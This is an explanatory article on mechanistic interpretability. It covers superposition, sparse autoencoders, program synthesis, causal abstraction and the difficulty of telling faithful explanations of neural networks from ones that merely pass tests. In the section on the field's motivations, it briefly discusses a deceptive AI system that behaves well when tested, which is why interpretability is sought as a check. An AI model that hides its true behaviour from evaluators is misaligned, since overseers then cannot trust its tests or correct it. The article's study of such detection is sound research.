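# Sparse autoencoders and program synthesis as ways to explain how neural networks compute

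## What would count as understanding a trained network?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. Engineers specify the form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training finds the numbers. Anyone who has the file can look at every number in it, but will learn very little about how the network does its task, which may be translating a sentence or adding two binary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out how such a network gets from its input to its output by studying its internals. Two of its methods rest on different ideas of what an explanation should look like. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into a long list of candidate features, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a tone of hesitation, which people can inspect one at a time.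 Program synthesis tries to produce ordinary source code that does what the network does.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of calculation is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1 outputs 2 when its inputs are 4 and 1. When its inputs are 2 and 3, the total is −1, so it outputs 0. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

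A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the input. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one internal point for one input. A layer of 500 neurons produces an activation with 500 entries, which one can picture as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in 500-dimensional space.

Training usually starts from random weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score. The score doesn't measure how easy the weights are to understand. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest networks that could solve simple tasks on lists of integers without error, and even those had weights that looked random. Part of the reason is that many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function (for example, swapping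 two neurons along with their connections changes nothing), and training arrives at an arbitrary one of them.

One of the two designs that matter most here is the recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At step t, it computes a new hidden state hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) from the old state and the current item, and then an output yₜ = g(hₜ). The functions f and g are the same at every step, so any information the network retains about earlier items must be stored in h.

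Modern language models use a design called the transformer. The network turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. That list begins the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its result. Attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which copies information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers are blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token's stream separately. The last step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. In large models, the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

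### What the field is after, and why

Programmers sometimes have to work out what software does from its compiled binary, the string of machine instructions, without the source code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the same task for transformers. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, extends the comparison by matching the weights to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. Someone can have a binary, which describes a program completely, and still not understand the program.

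Testing alone cannot establish how a network behaves on every input because, as Olah argues, the space of inputs grows exponentially with its dimension. A list of 300 binary digits already has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms, so no table of behaviour could cover them all. Source code avoids this problem by describing the mechanism, which can be short even when the table of its results is far too long to write out. As a first, rough standard, an explanation of a network should be small enough for a person to reason about and should still specify what happens on inputs nobody has tried.

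*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives several practical reasons for wanting to understand a trained network. Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, worries most about deception. A deceptive system would also behave well when tested, so its behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, and he wants something closer to a medical scan. He adds that seeing inside a network might let developers block misuse systematically instead of finding each weakness by trial. It might also allow networks to be used for decisions that legally require an explanation, such as mortgage assessments, and help scientists learn from networks that predict protein structures.

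Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, list three goals for the field: to diagnose whether a system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. The guarantee would come from formal verification, a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. They think the inner workings of language models are too messy for such proofs. So they propose to let a network learn the task, use automated tools to extract what it learned as conventional code, prove properties of the code, and then run the code in place of the network. They are optimistic because they think networks succeed through how well they learn. Training can follow a gradient, while a search through all possible programs has no gradient to follow. Once somebody has the algorithm, they argue, conventional software should run it about as well.

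This is easy to believe for a task like addition, but it is a rather bold conjecture for a language model, since much of what such a model has learned may have no compact form. A faithful translation into a hundred billion lines of code would be no easier to verify than the weights. Someone also has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that "no access without valid credentials" is simple to state formally, but they defer the requirement that a system not drive humanity extinct.

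How much understanding is enough depends on which of these goals one has. Finding one internal signal that accompanies lying might be enough to catch a model in a lie. Proving that a model won't fail requires explaining the whole mechanism, because any part left out could cause the failure. Some researchers have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that over the past year it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress.

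### Why single neurons make poor units of explanation

An obvious first step is to write down what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works in image networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to cars. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, neurons that respond to only one kind of thing appeared to be rare.

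*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered a reason. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. If each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, not necessarily aligned with any one neuron, then an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since each active feature also registers weakly as other features. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

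"Toy Models of Superposition" tests the idea on very small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

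*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions, an example small enough to work through by hand. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three vectors have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. Taking the dot product of an activation with a colour's direction, then applying ReLU, reads that colour back.

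| Colours present, at strength 1 | Activation | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, the readings recover it exactly. With two, they pick out the right colours but at half their strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for no colour at all, so no reading method could tell these two cases apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that if at most two colours are present, the two numbers determine the colour uniquely. Recovering the correct strengths then requires a better reading method than the one in the table.

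The two neurons here are the two coordinates. The first goes up with red and down with green or blue, and the second goes up with green and down with blue. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, so someone who labelled neurons one by one would conclude that the network has no clear structure, even though each of its three directions stands for one colour.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two neurons store two features at right angles, with both directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not overlap or interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models.

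*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), a long essay released in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata himself, had misread the well-known polysemantic neurons. He argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. Better tools explain part of the increase, and a looser standard may also contribute. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several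 of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has not yet published the technical paper behind it. For now, it is a good reason to be less confident in the superposition explanation, at least for neurons in MLP layers. It is less relevant to the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special status and there is little reason to expect one feature per coordinate.

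### Variables and rules

Even if this dispute were settled and every feature had a label, much of the work of explaining the network would remain. Olah observes that a reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. But a list of well-named variables doesn't show what the program does with them either. An explanation of a trained network therefore needs to identify both the variables it keeps and the rules that update them.

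Sparse autoencoders mainly help identify the variables a network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network with a large set of units, called latents, trained to rebuild the original network's activations with only a few latents active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature. A sparse autoencoder can show that a latent for "Texas" is active at some point in a sentence, but finding the rules that took the network from "Dallas" to "Texas" requires further work.

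Program synthesis is an attempt to answer both questions at once, because code that runs must contain both variables and rules. The term means automatically constructing a program that meets a specification. In programming by example, the specification is a set of inputs paired with the correct outputs. For example, the task might be to find a program from a few dozen pairs, one of which maps 1011 to 1101. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, including a useless one that stores the examples and looks them up, so methods generally prefer short programs in the hope that these will also be right on new inputs. The traditional approach is to search through candidate programs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Michaud and colleagues replace this search with training a neural network, which their method, MIPS, then converts into Python.

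The example above comes from a very simple device. A finite state machine has finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current input. This one tracks whether the number of ones seen so far is odd. It starts in the state "even" and follows four rules:

| Current state | Next digit | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
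| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

On the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 it passes through the states odd, odd, even and odd. If it outputs 1 for odd and 0 for even, the result is 1101. If s is the state, with 0 for even and 1 for odd, and x is the digit, one formula replaces the whole table: the new s is the remainder when s + x is divided by 2.

A recurrent network can learn this task, which makes the two questions concrete. Its hidden state might be a list of twenty numbers, none of which obviously represents "odd" or "even". But hidden states collected from thousands of sequences may fall into two tight clusters. The variable would then be which cluster the state is in, and the rule would be the table or, better, the formula. Describing a network as a finite state machine explains it only if nearly all the differences between its states don't matter and a handful of states is left. Every network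 that runs on a digital computer is loosely a finite state machine, since its memory has finitely many settings, but 128 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states.

The formula for s could still be the wrong explanation. Another network might keep a full count of the ones and output, at each step, whether the count is odd. Its outputs would match those of the two-state machine on any sequence short enough for the count to fit in its memory. The formula would predict all of those outputs correctly, but it would describe a variable that the network does not have.

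## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful to the network?

Suppose a network has learned the odd-or-even task for inputs of exactly ten digits and gives its answer after the last digit. Three people each write a program to explain how it works. The first program flips a single bit at every 1. The second counts the ones and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. The third stores the digits as they arrive and then looks up the answer in a table of 1,024 rows, one for each possible input.

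| Program | Memory after five digits | Possible states at that point | Answer on eleven digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | Odd or even | 2 | Correct |
| Count | A number from 0 to 5 | 6 | Correct |
| Table | The five digits themselves | 32 | None, as it has no such row |

All three programs give the right answer on every ten-digit input. Longer inputs would distinguish the table from the other two, but distinguishing the bit flip from the count requires looking at what the network holds in memory partway through.

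*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers have four main ways to check whether an explanation meets this standard. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they can compare the explanation's outputs with the network's, substitute the explanation for part of the network, change the network's internal states to see whether the explanation predicts the result, or prove mathematically that the explanation matches the network.

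### Comparing outputs

The easiest test is to run the network and the explanation on the same sample of inputs and count how often they agree. If they agree on all of 3,000 inputs drawn at random, one can say with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind.

The claim doesn't extend to other kinds of input. The network might count the ones, for example, but with a counter that sticks at 15. It would then answer "odd" after sixteen ones, an error that no test on ten-digit inputs could reveal. Matching outputs also don't establish which internal steps the network uses, as the three programs show.

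### Substitution and loss recovered

A substitution test replaces one part of the network, such as a layer, with the explanation of that part. The rest of the network runs as before, and the experimenter measures how much worse the whole network performs. The test is demanding because the substitute has to produce everything that later layers use.

For language models the usual measure is the loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large text. Loss recovered compares the loss with the substitute in place to two other values, one for the original network and one for the network with the part removed:

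loss recovered = (L_removed − L_substituted) / (L_removed − L_original)

If the loss is 9.0 with the layer removed, 3.3 with the substitute and 3.0 in the original network, the score is (9.0 − 3.3) / (9.0 − 3.0) = 0.95. A score of 1 means the substitute does as well as the original layer, and 0 means it does no better than removing the layer.

Even at a score of 0.95, the remaining gap of 0.3 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter on (geometric) average. The average also hides how the increase in loss is distributed across tokens. The loss might rise by 0.3 on every token, or by 10 on 3 percent of tokens and not at all on the rest. If the substitute raises the loss by 10 on only one token in 10,000, the score is still above 0.999. Such a score is therefore almost useless for finding out whether a model behaves differently in some rare and dangerous situation.

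The score also depends on the method of removal. Setting a layer's activations to zero often puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which makes L_removed very high and lets almost any substitute score well. If a less disruptive method, such as replacing each activation with its average, gave a loss of 4.0, the same substitute would score (4.0 − 3.3) / (4.0 − 3.0) = 0.7.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. He gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about the capitals of countries and picked out 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference barely changed when he gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions.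 Their values were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that it had removed anything about a particular country. An explanation consisting of 12 fixed numbers would therefore have scored almost perfectly against a baseline of zero.

Even with a sensible baseline and no rare failures, substitution tests only a part's inputs and outputs, so a giant lookup table for the layer would pass.

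### Intervening on internal states

An experimenter can test an explanation of the network's internal steps by changing an internal state and checking whether the network reacts as the explanation predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes removing a component as a test of whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and copying its activation from one run into another as a test of whether it is sufficient. This copying is called an interchange intervention.

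Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit that makes the procedure easy to follow. It takes four binary digits. One gate checks whether the first two are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and a final gate outputs 1 if both checks gave the same result. (This happens exactly when the number of ones is even, so the circuit is one more way to solve the odd-or-even task.) To test whether a network works like this circuit:

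1. Run the network on a base input, say 1100. Both pairs are equal, so the output is 1.
2. Run it on a source input, say 1000, where the first pair is unequal.
3. Run it on 1100 again, but overwrite the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair with their values from the source run.
4. Make the same change in the circuit. It now has "unequal" for the first pair and "equal" for the second, so it outputs 0. The network should do the same, although its input still has an even number of ones.

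Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the explanation and the network agree. It tests what happens when one intermediate result changes and the others don't, which no ordinary input can test.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Let L be the network, H the simpler program, τ a map that translates states of the network into states of the program, and ω a map that translates interventions. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

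τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the program.

A program can ignore detail and still be a causal abstraction of a network. If the network counts ones, the bit-flip program is a causal abstraction of it as long as the counter has room, because every odd count can be translated into "odd" and every even count into "even". But the counting program isn't a causal abstraction of a network that keeps only one bit, because that network's state is the same after one 1 as after three, and no translation can recover the count. So the two programs aren't always rivals. For a counting network, the bit-flip program is correct but leaves out the count, which explains why the network breaks down after fifteen ones.

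Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that is normally inactive. The edited direction combined a component that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but is normally inactive. Conversely, if two routes do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. The survey also warns that a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. Inserting the rebuilt activation therefore mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the rebuilding error, so the experimenter should add that error back.

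Explanations are also hard to grade. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction is all or nothing, whereas real explanations are usually partial. An explanation with 90 percent accuracy might be correct apart from a few gaps, or it might be wrong but often give the right answer.

### Proof

A formal proof replaces the sample with a guarantee for every input in a stated set. For ten digits one can simply run all 1,024 inputs. For sequences of any length, one could mark out two regions in the space of hidden states, E for even and O for odd, and prove the following:

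- The network starts in E.
- From any point of either region, a 0 leads to a point in the same region and a 1 leads to a point in the other.
- The network answers "even" from every point of E and "odd" from every point of O.

By induction, the network is then correct on inputs of every length. The proof also covers the internal steps, because it describes how the hidden state moves.

A proof is only as informative as the statement it proves. Checking all 1,024 inputs proves that the lookup table matches the network's outputs, but the table is still a poor explanation of a network that flips a bit. A proof that assumes exact real numbers may also fail on a computer that rounds. Proving that an extracted program, such as the adder that MIPS produced, meets a specification doesn't prove anything about the network it came from. Such a proof is enough for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which runs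 the program instead of the network, but not for someone who intends to keep using the network.

Nobody can enumerate the inputs to a large language model, and a proof like the one above would first require finding the right regions. Most evidence about large models therefore comes from substitution and intervention.

### When several explanations pass

Even perfect scores on these tests may not settle which explanation is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can fix its parameters uniquely, and researchers have borrowed the word for explanations. The argument that explanations of networks are not identifiable goes like this:

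1. Researchers accept an explanation as valid if it passes a stated test, such as perfect interchange intervention accuracy.
2. For a single network and a single behaviour, several explanations pass the test perfectly.
3. Some of these explanations conflict. At the same level of detail, they give different intermediate steps, or they locate the same steps in different neurons.
4. Conflicting explanations can't all describe what the network does.
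5. **Therefore** passing the test does not show that an explanation describes what the network does.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens, using networks small enough that they could try every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, the odd-or-even task for two digits. Their first search started from the network. They listed every circuit, meaning a subnetwork that connects inputs to the output, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. Then they looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate. Their second search started from the algorithm. They took two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

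One search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. A second search, which started from the algorithm, found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each of the two formulas.

These startling numbers can mislead because they count explanations as "different" without defining the term, and they are partly a result of the small task, since XOR has only four possible inputs. For example, a neuron that adds the two digits outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on those inputs. It looks like an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and like an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Both readings are coarse descriptions of the same sum, and they look incompatible mainly because the search allowed only logic gates.

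In follow-up experiments, Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the search from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from the algorithm. No network had exactly one circuit reading. But training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible explanations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These experiments don't show how bad the problem is in a language model, where nobody can list all the candidates.

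Yavuz offers a little evidence that the claim "these neurons produce the answer" can be true of two separate groups. He gave three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar), while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were less common when the model was confident, though he chose the cut-off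 for confidence after seeing some of the results.

Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour should care whether another group of neurons would have worked as well, because disabling one group would leave the other intact, though this may not matter to an engineer who wants to steer a model.

### Can simplicity or a limited mapping narrow the choice?

Choosing the simplest explanation that passes rules out the lookup table, but it can still select a wrong explanation. If the network has a counter that sticks at 15, the bit flip is the simpler explanation, but it gives the wrong prediction for sixteen ones. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a general habit of ascribing simpler algorithms may still lead to better predictions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone is enough to choose between explanations, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different account of a network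 because it uses one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

More targeted tests can sometimes help. If either of two parallel routes is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing either one alone will pass a fidelity test, so the test does not identify a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation unique in this case.

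Another reply is to limit how freely one may translate the network's states into the program's variables, though some freedom is necessary. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No groups of neurons in it matched the steps of the four-digit circuit until researchers rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. The standard method for finding such a rotation, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until interchange interventions give the predicted outputs.

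Too much freedom in choosing coordinates makes the test uninformative, as the lookup-table program shows. After five digits, its memory contains d₁ to d₅, and it has not computed whether the number of ones is odd. We can describe the same memory in different coordinates by keeping d₂ to d₅ and replacing d₁ with p, which is 1 if the five digits include an odd number of ones. This loses no information, since p and the other four digits determine d₁. If the base is 10000 and the source is 00000, swapping p changes it from 1 to 0, and translating back gives a memory of 00000. The table then returns the answer that the bit-flip program predicts. The same works for every other pair, so the table passes as a bit-flip program even though the translation, not the program, computed p.

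*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and has, for each possible output, a state that leads to it. The translation can then compute the algorithm's variable from the retained information and put the network in whatever state gives the required answer.

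Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such translations in practice. The task was to complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm under test had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear translation, it matched language models from the Pythia family perfectly even when their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. Random networks cause a similar problem for sparse autoencoders. With a linear translation, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This is a good reason to prefer linear translations, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally, and some features seem to have nonlinear encodings.

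A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that even when translations are restricted to linear ones, they can find variables that the network does not use. Suppose that one direction in the activations records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is plural. With these directions as coordinates, "the man" is at (−1, 0) and "the woman" is at (1, 0). If we treat the diagonal between them as the variable and copy its component from "the woman" into "the man", the state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model shifts towards a plural verb. The experiment seems to show that the model uses plural verbs for women, which no competent model of English does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in the language model Pythia-1B using a rotation and a small linear adjustment.

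The other case is one that a researcher might really believe. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and it had been proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods that language models use such a variable too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of translation identified a two-dimensional part of the activations where swapping the "carry" changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting that part lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random parts of the same size made no difference on average. This is strong evidence that the model adds without this variable, though it isn't conclusive, because accuracy did drop slightly and other parts of the model may have made up for the deletion.

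Another check is to test the translation on data it was not trained on. Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorised the names instead of finding a variable that the model uses.

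## How does a sparse autoencoder turn activations into features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate variables from a language model's activations alone. Distributed alignment search needs somebody to propose a variable first, such as the order of two names, and nobody has a list of candidates for most of what a language model does.

The method assumes that each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. The directions and weights are not known in advance, and the search for them is called sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to describe small patches of natural photographs. The directions they found looked like short edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

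Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. Sparse autoencoders became a common tool for this after *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) appeared in autumn 2023.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x with n entries into f, a list of m latent values, where m is usually much larger than n. The decoder turns f into x̂, an approximation of x. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

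f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of biases. Each row of W_enc holds the weights that detect one latent. Each column of W_dec is the direction that the same latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

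The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty. Because ReLU never outputs a negative number, ‖f‖₁ (the L1 norm) is just the sum of the latent values. The researcher chooses the constant λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Every decoder direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all the latent values and doubling all the directions.

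This loss has no term for meaning or for what the rest of the network does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a latent's effect on the network's output can then serve as an independent check.

The encoder is deliberately weak. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, a decoder with the right three directions can rebuild any mixture of two colours exactly, but no encoder of this form can find the right strengths. To give red a value of 1 for red alone, for red with green and for red with blue, the encoder would have to give red a value of 1 for everything, including pure green. A slower method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation would get the strengths right. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weak encoder because it can process billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might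 recover features that the network cannot access, since the network's own layers work much like the encoder.

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights together, so that each latent detects the same direction it adds. Bricken and colleagues let them differ, and found that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart than those directions did, which helps keep similar features from activating each other's latents. In a replication published alongside their study, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights, an angle of 60 degrees.

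### What the penalty rewards

An SAE with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no biases can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly in two ways. It can give the first two latents values of 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4, or give the third latent a value of 1, for a total of 1.0. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the penalty favours the third latent, which represents the combination of the first two. The total can't be smaller than the length of the vector being rebuilt, and a latent that points in the same direction as the vector reaches this minimum.

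If (1, 0) stood for the word "the" and (0, 1) for text about physics, the third latent would stand for "the" in physics text. Bricken and colleagues found many latents like this, including over a hundred in one SAE that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The penalty may have created them, or the network may really represent the combinations. Representing "the" in physics text would let it predict the next noun more sharply than adding separate predictions for "the" and for physics. Bricken and colleagues think this explanation is at least partly true, but the loss can't be used to tell which one is right. A similar pressure contributes to feature absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a more general one in some cases where the general one should apply.

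The penalty also makes latent values too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength 1, and the SAE has the right direction for it. If the latent has the value a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa. Its derivative, −2(1 − a) + λ, is zero at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a = 0.9, although a value of 1 would rebuild the activation perfectly. A feature of strength s gets the value s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, so at the same λ a feature of strength 0.05 gets the value zero.

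### From activations to labelled latents

The whole procedure has five steps, with the numbers here coming from Bricken and colleagues:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text, with its weights frozen, and save the activations at one internal point. They took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, which gave 10 billion activations.
2. Train the SAE on these activations in random order. They used 8,192 activations per step for a million steps and never repeated one.
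3. Run the trained SAE on many passages and, for each latent, collect those that give it the highest values. It is wise to add some with middling and low values, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning at the top of their range.
4. Ask a person or a language model to write a short label for what the passages have in common.
5. Use the label to predict the latent's values on other passages, and compare the predictions with the real values.

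Researchers can also test a label by intervention, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. They change the activation along the latent's decoder direction and check whether the network's output changes as the label suggests.

### What the 2023 studies found

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 wrote the labels, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real latent values. They printed the first five latents of one SAE in their arbitrary stored order, which gives a fairer impression than a selection of the best:

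| Label (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The label with the highest score covers at least two unrelated things, so a good score doesn't establish that a latent has one meaning.

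On average, the latents still scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Their advantage shrank in later layers. It was roughly gone by layer 4 against ICA, and minimal against every alternative in the last layer. SAEs may work less well in later layers, or the latents there may be best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

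Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the latents. One latent was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. In another test, the model completed sentences such as one in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. The researchers copied in latent values from a run that used a different name for Bob. They had to change fewer latents than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those of the other run.

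Bricken and colleagues used an even simpler network, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 25 percent of tokens where the latent is barely active and 98 percent at its higher values. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE for a second network, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a latent whose values correlated with this one's at 0.91.

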